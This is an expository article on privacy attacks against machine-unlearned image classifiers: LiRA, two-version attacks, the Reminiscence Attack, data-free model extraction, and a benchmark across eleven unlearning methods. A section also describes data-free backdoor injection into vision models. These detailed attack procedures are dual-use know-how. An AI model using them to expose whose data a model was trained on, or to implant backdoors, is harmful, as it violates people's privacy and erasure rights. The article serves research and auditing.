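# Attacks that recover forgotten training data from unlearned models, and the reference data they use

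## Machine unlearning and what an attacker can try to recover

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. The demand for it comes mainly from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the California Consumer Privacy Act and a similar Canadian statute let people require an organisation to erase their data, which is known as the right to be forgotten. People do use such rights. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of nearly 3.2 million requests to Google Search to delist web addresses over five years. Erasing a row from a database doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it, because that influence sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers therefore read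 the right as covering the model too.

The surest way to comply with a deletion request is to discard the original model and train a new one from scratch on the retained data, the records that stay in the training set. This is called exact unlearning, and the retrained model is the standard for judging faster methods. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) reduced the computation needed for retraining with a scheme named SISA. The owner splits the data into separate shards, trains one model per shard and combines their outputs, so a deletion requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes SISA as exact, while Chen and colleagues call it approximate. "Exact" seems the better label, since the owner retrains the affected part without the record.

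Approximate unlearning starts from the original model and adjusts its parameters until it resembles the retrained one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, give a formal version of "resembles". Training involves chance, so both procedures produce a spread of possible parameter values. For any set S of such values, the definition requires

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + ζ

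and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, nobody can tell the two procedures apart from their results, and the unlearning is exact. Some approximate methods come with a proof that ε and ζ are small. Many popular ones do not, and their developers rely on tests of the finished model instead.

Those tests should look for different things depending on whether the owner removes a whole class, such as every picture of one kind of object, or single samples scattered across the classes. A model that has properly forgotten a class should treat it as an out-of-distribution (OOD) class, meaning one it never learned to recognise. If it has forgotten single samples, it should treat them like fresh test data, which it will often classify correctly. In *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), retrained models had 0% accuracy on a removed class,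 but 88.9% on images removed individually, compared with 89.0% on test images. Getting every individually removed sample wrong is therefore not a sign of especially good forgetting, because it makes those samples stand out from test data.

### How the unlearning methods work

An image classifier, for example, computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class an image could belong to. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 4, 0 and 0 become 96.5%, 1.8% and 1.8%. The loss measures how wrong the answer is, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. Here the loss is 0.04 if the first class is correct and 4.0 if the second is. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Fine-tuning is further training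 of an already trained model, usually brief and in small steps.

The loss landscape is a way to picture training. Each location is one setting of all the parameters, and its height is the loss on some chosen data. Training moves downhill. Two models can give nearly identical answers from different locations, and one of them may be just above a valley for the forgotten data, where a few steps of fine-tuning would lower its loss on that data. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "shallow." In one experiment, they trained classifiers on images in which protective noise disguised one class, unlearned that class in several ways, and then let a recovery procedure move the parameters a short distance. Among the unlearning methods, only fine-tuning produced a model that stayed close to the retrained one, while the models from influence unlearning and gradient ascent clearly departed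 from it.

Those are three of the eleven approximate methods that Xiao and colleagues attack. Six are basic techniques:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retained data alone, in the expectation that performance on everything else will decay.
- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forgotten data, moving the parameters so as to raise its loss.
- Random labelling trains the model on the forgotten data with arbitrary labels in place of the true ones.
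- Influence unlearning estimates, from the slope and curvature of the loss, how the parameters would differ without the forgotten data, and applies that difference directly.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the parameters. The Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sensitive the model's outputs on the retained data are to each parameter, sets the size of the noise.
- Boundary unlearning shifts the dividing lines between classes to imitate the behaviour of a retrained model.

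The other five refine or combine these:

- l1 sparsity, the proposal of Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, pushes many parameters to zero, which narrows the gap between approximate unlearning and retraining.
- SalUn, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), *SalUn*, finds the parameters that matter most for the forgotten data and concentrates the unlearning on them.
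- SCRUB trains a "student" model to follow the original model, its "teacher", except on the forgotten data.
- SFRon combines gradient ascent on the forgotten data with ordinary training on the retained data, and weights the updates towards the parameters that matter most.
- RUM sorts the forgotten data into groups of similar samples and applies a suitable method to each group.

The main advantage of approximate unlearning is speed. On a small image classifier, Jia and colleagues found that gradient ascent took 2% of the time needed for retraining, fine-tuning 6% and influence unlearning 8%. Fisher forgetting took 90%, which leaves little reason to use it. But the faster methods are not always reliable. Fan and colleagues found that a method that came close to retraining when it removed 10% of the data did not necessarily do so at 50%, and that the results of influence unlearning varied a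 good deal with its settings.

### Membership inference, shadow models and LiRA

Most tests of whether forgetting worked borrow from older privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether an attacker who has a record and can query a model can tell if that record was in the training set. Knowing this can be harmful by itself. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease.

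Their attack exploits the fact that models tend to behave differently on training data than on new data. The attacker first trains shadow models, which imitate the target but whose training sets the attacker knows. The attacker then trains a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to separate members of the training set from non-members. Against models that commercial services had built from 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. The data used to train the shadow models is an early case of reference data, which is any data other than the target that the attacker uses to steer, calibrate or compare.

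A cruder attack skips the shadow models and flags every sample whose loss is low. Its weakness is that some samples are simply easy, and a model will have a low loss on them whether or not they were in its training set. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrects for this one sample at a time:

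1. The attacker trains many shadow models (256 in most of the experiments), half of them with the target sample in the training set and half without.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p of the sample's true class and converts it to log(p/(1−p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that had the sample and another to those that did not.
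4. The attacker queries the target model and computes how much likelier its value is under the first curve than under the second.

The image above got 96.5% on its true class, which converts to 3.3. If the shadow models average 4 with the image and 1 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, a value of 3.3 is about 11 times likelier for a member. If the image is so easy that shadow models average 3.2 even without it, the same value counts slightly against membership. An "offline" version that needs less computation trains only the shadow models without the sample and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member.

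LiRA gives each sample a score, and the attacker must choose a threshold above which to declare membership. Suppose the attacker tests 100 forgotten samples and 100 that were never in the training set, and the chosen threshold flags 60 of the forgotten samples and 10 of the others. The true-positive rate (TPR) is 60% and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 10%, which is also commonly written as a TPR of 60% at 0.1 FPR. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on the two groups, is (60% + 90%)/2 = 75%. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds and is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing would give 50% balanced accuracy, a TPR of 10% at 0.1 FPR, and an AUC of 0.5.

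These scores can differ widely for the same attack. On a standard set of small images, Carlini and colleagues found that the crude loss attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60% but a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack was good at identifying non-members but could not identify members with confidence. LiRA's balanced accuracy was only a little higher, at 63.8%, but it identified 8.4% of members at the same FPR. The FPR of 0.1 that Xiao and colleagues use is easy to confuse with the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommend, but it is a hundred times looser, allowing one false alarm in ten non-members.

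Even a good score can mislead when members are rare. If only 100 of 1,000 candidates are members, the attacker in the example flags 60 of them along with 90 non-members, so most of its accusations are wrong. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retested LiRA with members at 10% or less of the candidates, models trained to avoid overfitting, and thresholds set using only shadow models. The share of correct accusations often fell from near-perfect to much lower, and at very strict thresholds the samples LiRA flagged changed considerably from one training run to the next. LiRA is still the main benchmark, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes.

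### The ladder of recovery

An attacker can try to recover four kinds of information about forgotten data, listed here from least to most revealing. The first is membership, where the attacker already has the data and learns only that it was once in the training set. The second is the label, meaning the class the data belonged to. The third is approximate content, an image or record that resembles what the owner removed. The fourth is exact content, the removed record or text itself.

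Surveys tend to blur these differences. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, group membership inference and model inversion together as "information-stealing attacks". *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) instead treats attacks that recover part or all of a training sample as stronger than membership inference. The Reminiscence Attack, which briefly retrains an unlearned model on a suspected class, is often listed with reconstruction attacks, but it belongs at the lowest level because it reconstructs nothing. The attacker must supply examples of the suspected class and learns only whether that class was once in the training set.

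Model inversion, an older technique, produces features typical of a class, and Shokri and colleagues stress that its output is not an actual member of the training set. Those features reveal something about everyone in the class, including people whose data the model never had. Even an attack that reconstructs individual samples does not always let an attacker determine membership. Chen and colleagues discuss Updates-Leak, which reconstructs newly added training samples by comparing a model before and after an update. The reconstructed images were not very close to the originals, and with no agreed measure of similarity, an attacker could not use them to decide whether a given picture had been in the data.

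### One version of the model or two

Attacks also differ in the access they require. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. For unlearning, it matters more whether the attacker can access one version of the model or two.

A one-version attack uses only the unlearned model to look for a residual, a measurable difference between the model's responses to forgotten data and to data that were never in its training set. A model retrained without the forgotten data shows no such difference beyond chance, so these attacks depend on flaws in approximate unlearning. A two-version attack compares the unlearned model with the original. Perfect unlearning does not protect against this attack, because the change between versions is the evidence. If a model's answer about one person's record shifts just after a deletion, the owner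 probably deleted that record. Withholding the original model does not prevent the comparison if an attacker saved its answers to earlier queries.

Chen and colleagues were the first to show that unlearning can expose the data it removes. Their attacker has black-box access and records the model's class probabilities for a target sample before and after the deletion. A second classifier takes the two lists of probabilities, either side by side or as a difference, and predicts whether the sample was in the original training set but not in the new one. To train that classifier, the attacker builds shadow models that imitate the original training and the unlearning. The default setup used 20 shadow original models, each with 100 copies, each retrained without one sample, although five shadow originals were enough.

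In the main experiments, the model owner used full retraining, the best form of unlearning. For a decision tree that predicts people's income, ordinary membership inference on the original model did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.497, while the two-version attack reached 0.882. Deletion exposed the sample even though the tree hardly overfitted, which would usually suggest that its training data was fairly safe. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. On a small neural network for handwritten digits, the two-version attack reached only 0.511, compared with 0.496 for the ordinary attack.

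The reference data did not have to match the target's closely. When the attacker trained the shadow models on a different but related dataset, the AUC for a decision tree fell only from 0.944 to 0.931. Deleting samples in groups weakened the attack more. For a logistic regression target, the AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when ten samples, 0.2% of the training set, were deleted together, because the other deletions partly masked the effect of each one. SISA also weakened the attack, probably because combining the outputs of several models dilutes the effect of any one sample.

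## Detecting a forgotten class with the Reminiscence Attack

An attacker who never queried the original model can examine only the unlearned one, whose outputs for a removed class may look just like those of a model retrained without that class. The Reminiscence Attack of Xiao and colleagues gets more information by briefly training the unlearned model again. The attacker picks a class that the owner may have removed, trains the model on some images of it, and counts the steps until the model classifies most of them correctly. If the model learns the class unusually fast, it has probably learned it before.

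### What the attacker has

The basic version of the attack requires white-box access, because training a model changes its parameters. The attacker works on a private copy, so the owner notices nothing. The attacker also knows the model's task, such as classifying photographs by the objects they show, and has two sets of images, one from the suspected class and one of reference data from other classes. The attack doesn't require the original model, the retained data or the name of the unlearning method. LiRA requires more in one respect, because building good shadow models requires knowing the target's architecture and training settings.

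Suppose a company runs a face-recognition system with one class per person. A successful attack would reveal that the company had a certain person's photographs and later deleted them, perhaps at that person's request.

Xiao and colleagues tested the class attack on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 500 training images in each of 100 classes. They also tested it on CIFAR-20, which merges the same images into 20 broader classes of 2,500 images each, such as fruit and vegetables. The attacker had 75 images from the class on CIFAR-20 (3% of its data) and 100 on CIFAR-100 (20%).

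When the suspected class was the forgotten one, these were images from the forgotten data. This assumption favours the attacker, who in practice would more often have other pictures of the same person or kind of object. Such pictures would probably work too, since a classifier that has learned a class usually recognises new examples of it, but the classifier experiments do not show how much accuracy the attack would lose. The attacker used public photographs only in a separate test on an image generator.

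### Why a forgotten class comes back quickly

Xiao and colleagues express the residual as an average:

residual = average of d(model's behaviour on forgotten data, model's behaviour on data it never saw)

Here d is any measure of difference that suits the task. For a removed class, the comparison data come from other classes outside the training set. Earlier one-version attacks measured this difference in the model's outputs. The Reminiscence Attack measures it in how the outputs change during further training, which can differ between two classes even if the model currently misclassifies every example of both.

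The reason is shallow forgetting, which leaves the model close to a minimum in the loss for the forgotten data. Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around unlearned models and found the models on a plateau, where the loss is high and changes little, close to a sharp minimum for the forgotten class. For a class the model had never seen, the same amount of fine-tuning did not produce a comparable drop in loss.

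This pattern appeared in two kinds of network, a vision transformer on CIFAR-20 and the older convolutional design ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The plots are flat slices through a space with millions of dimensions, so they illustrate the idea but are weaker evidence for it than the measured gap in relearning speed.

The minimum may stay so close because the model's hidden layers still group the forgotten images together. These layers convert an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer converts the features into logits. Xiao and colleagues found that class residuals persist when the deeper hidden layers still give the forgotten images similar features, even though the model misclassifies them. Such a model can relearn the class by labeling this existing group, whereas it may first have to form a group for an unfamiliar class.

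The attacker measures how quickly the model learns a class instead of its final accuracy, because with enough training the model would learn almost any class and the forgotten one would no longer stand out.

### The two-part loss and its reference data

Training on the suspected class alone would be a crude test, because many parameter changes can lower the loss on 75 images and only some of them lead towards the old minimum. The retained data would be the ideal guide. The original model had a low loss on both the retained and the forgotten data, so there is a region near the unlearned model where both losses are low. Lowering the loss on a forgotten class while keeping it low on the retained data moves the model towards that region, which speeds up training. A class the model never learned has no such region nearby, so keeping the loss low on the retained data slows its training. This widens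 the gap in training speed that the attacker wants to measure.

Outsiders rarely have the retained data. Xiao and colleagues therefore substitute images from OOD classes other than the suspected one. These images have no correct label among the model's classes, so the attacker can't train on them in the usual way. Instead, the attacker keeps a frozen copy of the unlearned model and penalises any change from its outputs on the reference images. This penalty is the logit constraint, and it forms the second part of the loss:

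L = average over suspected images of CE(y, F(x)) + average over reference images of CE(F₀(x), F(x))

F is the copy in training, F₀ is the frozen copy, x is an image and y is the label that the attacker assigns to the suspected class. CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ q·ln(p), summed over the classes, where q is the target probability of each class and p is the model's probability. In the first part, the target assigns probability 1 to y, so the formula reduces to the ordinary loss with y as the correct class.

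To see how the second part works, suppose a model with three classes initially gives a reference image probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The cross-entropy starts at 0.90, the lowest possible value for that image. If training changes the probabilities to 30%, 60% and 10%, it rises to 1.11. If the model starts assigning every image to the third class and gives 10%, 10% and 80%, it rises to 2.09. Because the cross-entropy starts at its minimum, the constraint has no effect on the first training step. It takes effect once training on the suspected class has changed the model's probabilities for the reference images.

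Without the constraint, the model could reach 100% accuracy on the suspected images by labeling every image y, without learning anything about the class. This would work for both forgotten and unfamiliar classes, so the model might reach the accuracy threshold after a similar number of steps in either case, and the attack couldn't tell them apart. The reference images discourage this shortcut because the model has to keep giving them their old answers.

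The attacker must also choose y, which the pseudocode takes as an input but gives no procedure for choosing. An obvious candidate is an output the model no longer uses, since many unlearning methods leave the removed class's output in place. If the attacker picks that output, whatever remains of its old parameters could add to the forgotten class's head start.

The reference images outnumbered the suspected ones by 14 to 1 on CIFAR-20 and 6 to 1 on CIFAR-100, or roughly 1,050 and 600 reference images. Each part of the loss is averaged over its own set, so all 1,050 reference images together count as much as the 75 suspected ones. The larger set therefore doesn't give the constraint extra weight, but it does require the model to preserve its predictions on more kinds of image.

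Xiao and colleagues describe the reference images as OOD but do not say where they came from. In each CIFAR-20 trial, they unlearned one class and left five others out of training for comparison, so the model still recognised 14 classes. The ratio of 14 to 1 would fit a reference set drawn equally from those 14 retained classes, but that may be a coincidence. The same explanation does not fit the ratio of 6 to 1 on CIFAR-100, where 94 classes remained. The source matters because images from retained classes would be a better guide than an outsider could normally get.

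### Where the logit constraint came from

The constraint comes from research on a different attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. On other inputs, the model works normally. Attackers usually implant a backdoor by training on the model's original data together with copies that carry the trigger. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, implanted one without any data from the model's real task. Like the Reminiscence Attack, their method had to train something new into a finished model without ruining the rest of it.

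Their loss has two parts as well:

L = L₀ + λ·L₁

L₁ trains the model to classify substitute images that carry the trigger as the attacker's chosen label. L₀ keeps the outputs on clean substitute images close to those of the original model. λ sets the weight of L₁ relative to L₀. If λ is 1 and images of the suspected class replace the triggered images, the result has the same form as the loss of Xiao and colleagues.

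The substitute images can be very different from the model's normal inputs. Lv and colleagues implanted a backdoor in a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The model's accuracy on its normal task was 80.54% with real ImageNet images as the substitutes and 79.74% with photographs of celebrities' faces, and the trigger worked every time with the faces. When they kept the faces but replaced their loss with a standard backdoor method, the trigger still worked almost perfectly, but accuracy on the normal task fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. This is the most direct evidence that training a model on unrelated images without constraining its outputs can ruin its normal performance.

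Keeping the outputs steady on the substitute images also kept them fairly steady on the real data, which the attacker never had. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, Lv and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the logits before and after the attack, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It was 0.9999 on the substitute images and 0.9746 on the real ones.

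The substitute set did not have to be large either. Lv and colleagues filtered out images that resembled one another in both appearance and logits. After they discarded 98% of the substitute data for a vision transformer, the trigger still worked every time, and accuracy on the normal task was 78.59% instead of 78.68%. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, although the remaining 2% was still over 3,000 images, about three times as many as Xiao and colleagues used on CIFAR-20.

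Lv and colleagues also found that with λ fixed at 1, the models lost 13.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on a face-recognition task and 10.7 on traffic signs. Adjusting λ during training cut the drop on CIFAR-10 to about one point. In the Reminiscence Attack, Xiao and colleagues weight the two parts equally throughout. Their attack can tolerate more damage because the attacker discards the copy after at most 75 steps, whereas a backdoored model must pass as a healthy one. Still, with equal weights, the constraint may only weakly limit how much the model changes.

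### From training steps to a score

The number of training steps that the model needs to reach a set accuracy on the suspected images is the resonance index. It depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, so the attacker measures it at four rates. The full procedure is:

1. Copy the unlearned model, and keep a frozen version for the logit constraint.
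2. Train the copy on the two-part loss at a learning rate of 0.001, checking its accuracy on the suspected images after every step.
3. Stop when the accuracy passes the threshold, and record the number of steps. If the copy has not got there after 75 steps, stop and record 75. (The pseudocode does not cover this case, but 75 is the natural value.)
4. Start again from a fresh copy at rates of 0.005, 0.007 and 0.01.
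5. Combine the four indexes into a score:

score = 1 − (sum of the four indexes) / (4 × 75)

A high score means fast relearning. The following invented figures show what a clear result could look like:

| Learning rate | Index for a forgotten class | Index for a class the model never saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 75 |
| 0.005 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.007 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 40 |
| Sum | 25 | 225 |
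| Score | 1 − 25/300 = 0.92 | 1 − 225/300 = 0.25 |

The attacker concludes that the owner removed the class if its score is above some cut-off. With these two classes, any cut-off between 0.25 and 0.92 would work, but with a single suspected class the attacker has to know what an ordinary score looks like. The attacker could find out by running the same procedure on several classes that the model almost certainly never saw. Each class takes at most 300 training steps, far less computation than training LiRA's shadow models. Reference data would then be used both to steer the training and to calibrate the score.

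Averaging over learning rates is useful because the best rate depends on the unlearning method, which the attacker may not know. Xiao and colleagues tried single rates on CIFAR-20 and compared the resonance indexes of forgotten and unseen classes. The gap was widest at a rate of 0.001 for most unlearning methods, but not for gradient ascent or the related method SFRon. At 0.1, the attack failed completely. Averaging worked better than a single rate and didn't need to be tuned to the unlearning method.

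Suppose that, in the invented example, 0.001 had been too slow for both classes, so that the forgotten class also got an index of 75 at that rate. Its score would fall from 0.92 to 0.70, still far above 0.25. An attacker who had used only that rate would have seen no difference between them.

Xiao and colleagues set the accuracy threshold at 75% in the description of their experiments but at 90% in the pseudocode. The lower figure is better supported, since thresholds between 70% and 80% gave the best results in their tests against all five unlearning methods. With 75 suspected images, the model must get 57 right to pass the 75% mark and 68 to pass the 90% mark. A high threshold therefore makes the index depend on a few difficult images, which may be slow to learn whether or not the model has seen the class before. If the threshold is very low, the model may reach it quickly even on an unfamiliar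 class.

### What nobody tested about the reference data

Xiao and colleagues varied only the learning rate and the threshold in the class attack. They did not compare different sources of reference images, change the ratios or adjust the weight of the constraint. They also did not run the attack on classifiers without reference data, so their results show how well the whole procedure works, but not how much the constraint contributes to its success.

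The constraint from the reference data may matter less than the reasoning behind it suggests. In their test on an image generator, Xiao and colleagues dropped the reference data because fine-tuning on the suspected person's photographs alone separated forgotten people from unfamiliar ones. However, this result may not carry over to classifiers, which have a fixed list of answers and can learn to give the same one to every input. The best evidence that classifiers need the constraint is still the collapse to 0.1% accuracy that Lv and colleagues saw, though their attack had a different aim and measure of success.

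A useful experiment would run the class attack with no reference data, then with images from unrelated datasets, then with real retained data. If all three gave similar accuracy, the attack would be easier to carry out than Xiao and colleagues assume. If only the retained data worked well, outsiders would pose much less of a threat.

### Easy classes can look like forgotten ones

A class that is easy to learn can also produce a low resonance index. A model that already tells dogs from cats and horses has features that help identify wolves, so it might learn to recognise wolves within a few steps even if it had never seen one. LiRA handles this problem for single samples by checking how models trained without the sample respond to it. The Reminiscence Attack has no equivalent check for classes and instead compares the suspected class with other classes, which may be easier or harder to learn.

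On average, this does not create false evidence. When Xiao and colleagues attacked retrained models, the balanced accuracy was 50% on both datasets, the same as guessing. They picked the classes at random in every trial, so easy classes were as likely to be among the unseen ones as among the removed ones. But an attacker who suspects a single class may still wrongly conclude that the owner removed it if that class happens to be easy.

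Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, raise a related objection to every method that relearns a class from labelled examples. The examples may teach the model the class from scratch, even when little of the old knowledge remains. Their own test, designed for auditing unlearned models, uses no real images at all. It requires the model's parameters and the identity of the forgotten class:

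1. The auditor generates random lists of numbers in the format of the model's features and feeds them straight into the output layer.
2. For each retained class, the auditor keeps the lists that the output layer assigns to it most confidently, with their labels unchanged.
3. The auditor also takes the lists that the layer assigns least confidently, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and labels them as the forgotten class.
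4. The auditor retrains only the output layer on both groups, leaving the rest of the model as it was.
5. The auditor tests the result on real images.

If the model now recognises real images of the forgotten class without having been shown any examples, its features must already have been able to separate that class from the others. The confident lists in step 2 serve much the same purpose as the reference data in the Reminiscence Attack, and the auditor gets them from the model alone.

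Separable features do not prove that a model was once trained on a class, because a model trained on dogs may easily separate wolves it has never seen. Dehghani and colleagues therefore run the same test on a model retrained without the class and subtract its score from the unlearned model's. They tried this on three image datasets with three kinds of network. Several leading unlearning methods left the class substantially recoverable, but only some left it more recoverable than it was from the matching retrained model. For the others, general-purpose features could explain the recovery. Even a clearly higher score does not show that the unlearned model memorised particular training images.

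A single run of the Reminiscence Attack lacks this control. Comparing learning speed against unseen classes partly answers the objection, since a model learning every class from scratch should not, on average, learn the forgotten ones faster. To settle the question for one class, someone would have to train a model without that class and measure how fast it then learns it. The model's owner can do this with the retained data, but an outside attacker usually cannot, so the same resonance index is stronger evidence in an audit than in an attack.

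### Attacking through queries alone

When Xiao and colleagues have only black-box access to a model, they first build a substitute for it (model extraction) and then run the Reminiscence Attack on the substitute. Their extraction method, from *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), requires no images from the target's training set.

The method trains the substitute against a second network, a generator, which learns to produce artificial images for which the outputs of the substitute and the target differ. The attacker sends these images to the target, records its outputs and trains the substitute to match them. As the substitute improves, the generator has to find new images where the two differ. To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's outputs would change if an image changed slightly. The target's parameters are hidden, so the attacker has to estimate this from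 the outputs.

The substitute learns better from logits than from probabilities, and the attacker can recover the logits except for a constant shared by all classes, because the logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus that constant. For example, logits of 4, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 96.5%, 1.8% and 1.8%, whose logarithms are about −0.04, −4.0 and −4.0. The gap of 4 between the first class and the others is preserved.

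Xiao and colleagues allowed 20 million queries on CIFAR-20 and 30 million on CIFAR-100, and tested four unlearning methods. The substitutes were imperfect. Their fidelity, normally the share of images on which a substitute and its target give the same answer, ranged from 69% to 79%. The attack on them still worked:

| Dataset and unlearning method | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy | White-box TPR at 0.1 FPR | Black-box TPR at 0.1 FPR |
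|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, fine-tuning | 87.0% | 83.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-20, gradient ascent | 71.0% | 65.5% | 43.8% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-20, random labelling | 95.5% | 82.5% | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-20, influence unlearning | 89.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | 86.3% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient ascent | 60.2% | 58.5% | 31.3% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100, random labelling | 82.5% | 76.3% | 81.5% | 57.5% |
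| CIFAR-100, influence unlearning | 89.2% | 80.3% | 89.8% | 65.0% |

The white-box figures are balanced accuracies, and the black-box ones presumably are too, although Xiao and colleagues label them only as accuracy. If so, the attack was about seven percentage points less accurate on average when the attacker could only query the model. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the black-box attack nearly matches the white-box one. That is fair for gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, where the difference was under two points, but generous for random labelling on CIFAR-20, where it was 13.

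The TPR was higher in the black-box setting for fine-tuning and gradient ascent on both datasets. There is no obvious reason why a rough substitute would reveal more than the model itself, so the difference is probably noise. Each trial had only one forgotten class, and with a few dozen trials, a few classes crossing the cut-off can change the TPR by ten points or more.

The residual survives extraction even though the attacker trains the substitute on artificial images and includes no picture of the forgotten class until the Reminiscence Attack begins. Whatever helps the substitute relearn that class must come from the target's outputs on unrelated images. Keeping the target's parameters secret therefore does not fully protect a forgotten class.

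The number of queries is a more practical obstacle. Xiao and colleagues report that the attack took 9,160 seconds in total on CIFAR-20, about two and a half hours, and 13,600 seconds on CIFAR-100. If these times include the extraction, the target was answering around 2,200 queries a second, which is easy for a model on the attacker's own computer but not for one behind a commercial service. At ten queries a second, 20 million would take 23 days. The owner could also charge for each query, limit the number per customer or look for users who send millions of strange artificial images.

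The attack also depends on the target returning its full list of probabilities. *MisGUIDE* (2024), a paper on defending against extraction, lists this requirement and the need for about 20 million queries as the main weaknesses of such methods. An owner could return only the name of the most likely class. That may not prevent extraction, because newer methods such as DFMS and DisGUIDE work from class names alone. Xiao and colleagues did not try the Reminiscence Attack on substitutes built that way, and a class name carries much less information about the target's other classes than a full list of probabilities does.

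## Eleven unlearning methods tested against the class attack

The query-only tests covered four unlearning methods. With full access to the parameters, Xiao and colleagues attacked eleven. They used the class attack on all of these except Fisher forgetting, which they tested only on single samples. Boundary unlearning appears only in the class tests.

### How the benchmark works

The CIFAR-20 classifier was a vision transformer and the CIFAR-100 classifier was a ResNet-18. In each trial, Xiao and colleagues picked five classes at random and left them out of training. They used five because a single class might be unusually easy or hard to learn. They trained an original model on the remaining classes, used the method under test to make it forget one of them, and ran the attack on the forgotten class and the five unseen ones. A perfect attack would flag only the forgotten class. The 50 trials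 gave 300 results, 50 for forgotten classes and 250 for unseen ones. A model retrained without the forgotten class served as the control.

Xiao and colleagues compared the Reminiscence Attack with two older attacks, LiRA and MIA-UP. MIA-UP, a membership inference attack on "user privacy", comes from the paper that introduced SCRUB. Its attacker trains shadow models, applies the owner's unlearning method to them, and then trains a classifier to separate their outputs for unlearned data from their outputs for data they were never trained on. LiRA and MIA-UP both target single samples, so Xiao and colleagues ran each attack on many images of each suspected class and used the share of flagged images as the class's score.

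In most respects, these rival attacks had more data and information. They used as many images as the class has in the training set, up to 2,500, while the Reminiscence Attack used 75 or 100. Like LiRA, MIA-UP requires knowing the target's architecture and training settings, and it also requires the unlearning method. But both rivals examine only the unlearned model's current outputs, without training it further.

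The table gives balanced accuracies in percent, where guessing scores 50. "ReA" is the Reminiscence Attack.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-20: ReA | LiRA | MIA-UP | CIFAR-100: ReA | LiRA | MIA-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (control) | 50.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Random labelling | 95.5 | 50.0 | 61.4 | 82.5 | 69.0 | 56.6 |
| SalUn | 95.3 | 59.3 | 67.4 | 81.3 | 69.2 | 64.3 |
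| Boundary unlearning | 91.1 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| Influence unlearning | 89.0 | 64.7 | 69.0 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.0 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 |
| RUM | 85.6 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 82.8 | 66.9 | 54.1 |
| SFRon | 84.3 | 89.0 | 73.1 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.0 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 60.2 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| SCRUB | 68.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 52.7 |
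| l1 sparsity | 63.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 62.7 | 59.5 | 55.5 |

The Reminiscence Attack scored above 80% against seven of the ten methods on CIFAR-20 and six on CIFAR-100. Gradient ascent, SCRUB and l1 sparsity resisted it best on both datasets, limiting its score to between 60% and 71%. Only Xiao and colleagues' own defence kept the score close to guessing.

### Where the older attacks do better

The Reminiscence Attack lost to another attack in three cases. LiRA did better against SFRon on CIFAR-20 and SCRUB on CIFAR-100, and MIA-UP did better against SFRon on CIFAR-100. The Reminiscence Attack led LiRA by only 1.5 points against influence unlearning on CIFAR-100.

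SFRon probably does badly against the older attacks because its outputs reveal what it removed. In a separate check on CIFAR-20, a standard membership test flagged 87.4% of the images SFRon had removed, compared with 1.7% for the retrained model. An attacker who can identify the removed data from the outputs gains little by training the model further. Since the attacks detect different traces, a careful auditor would run more than one.

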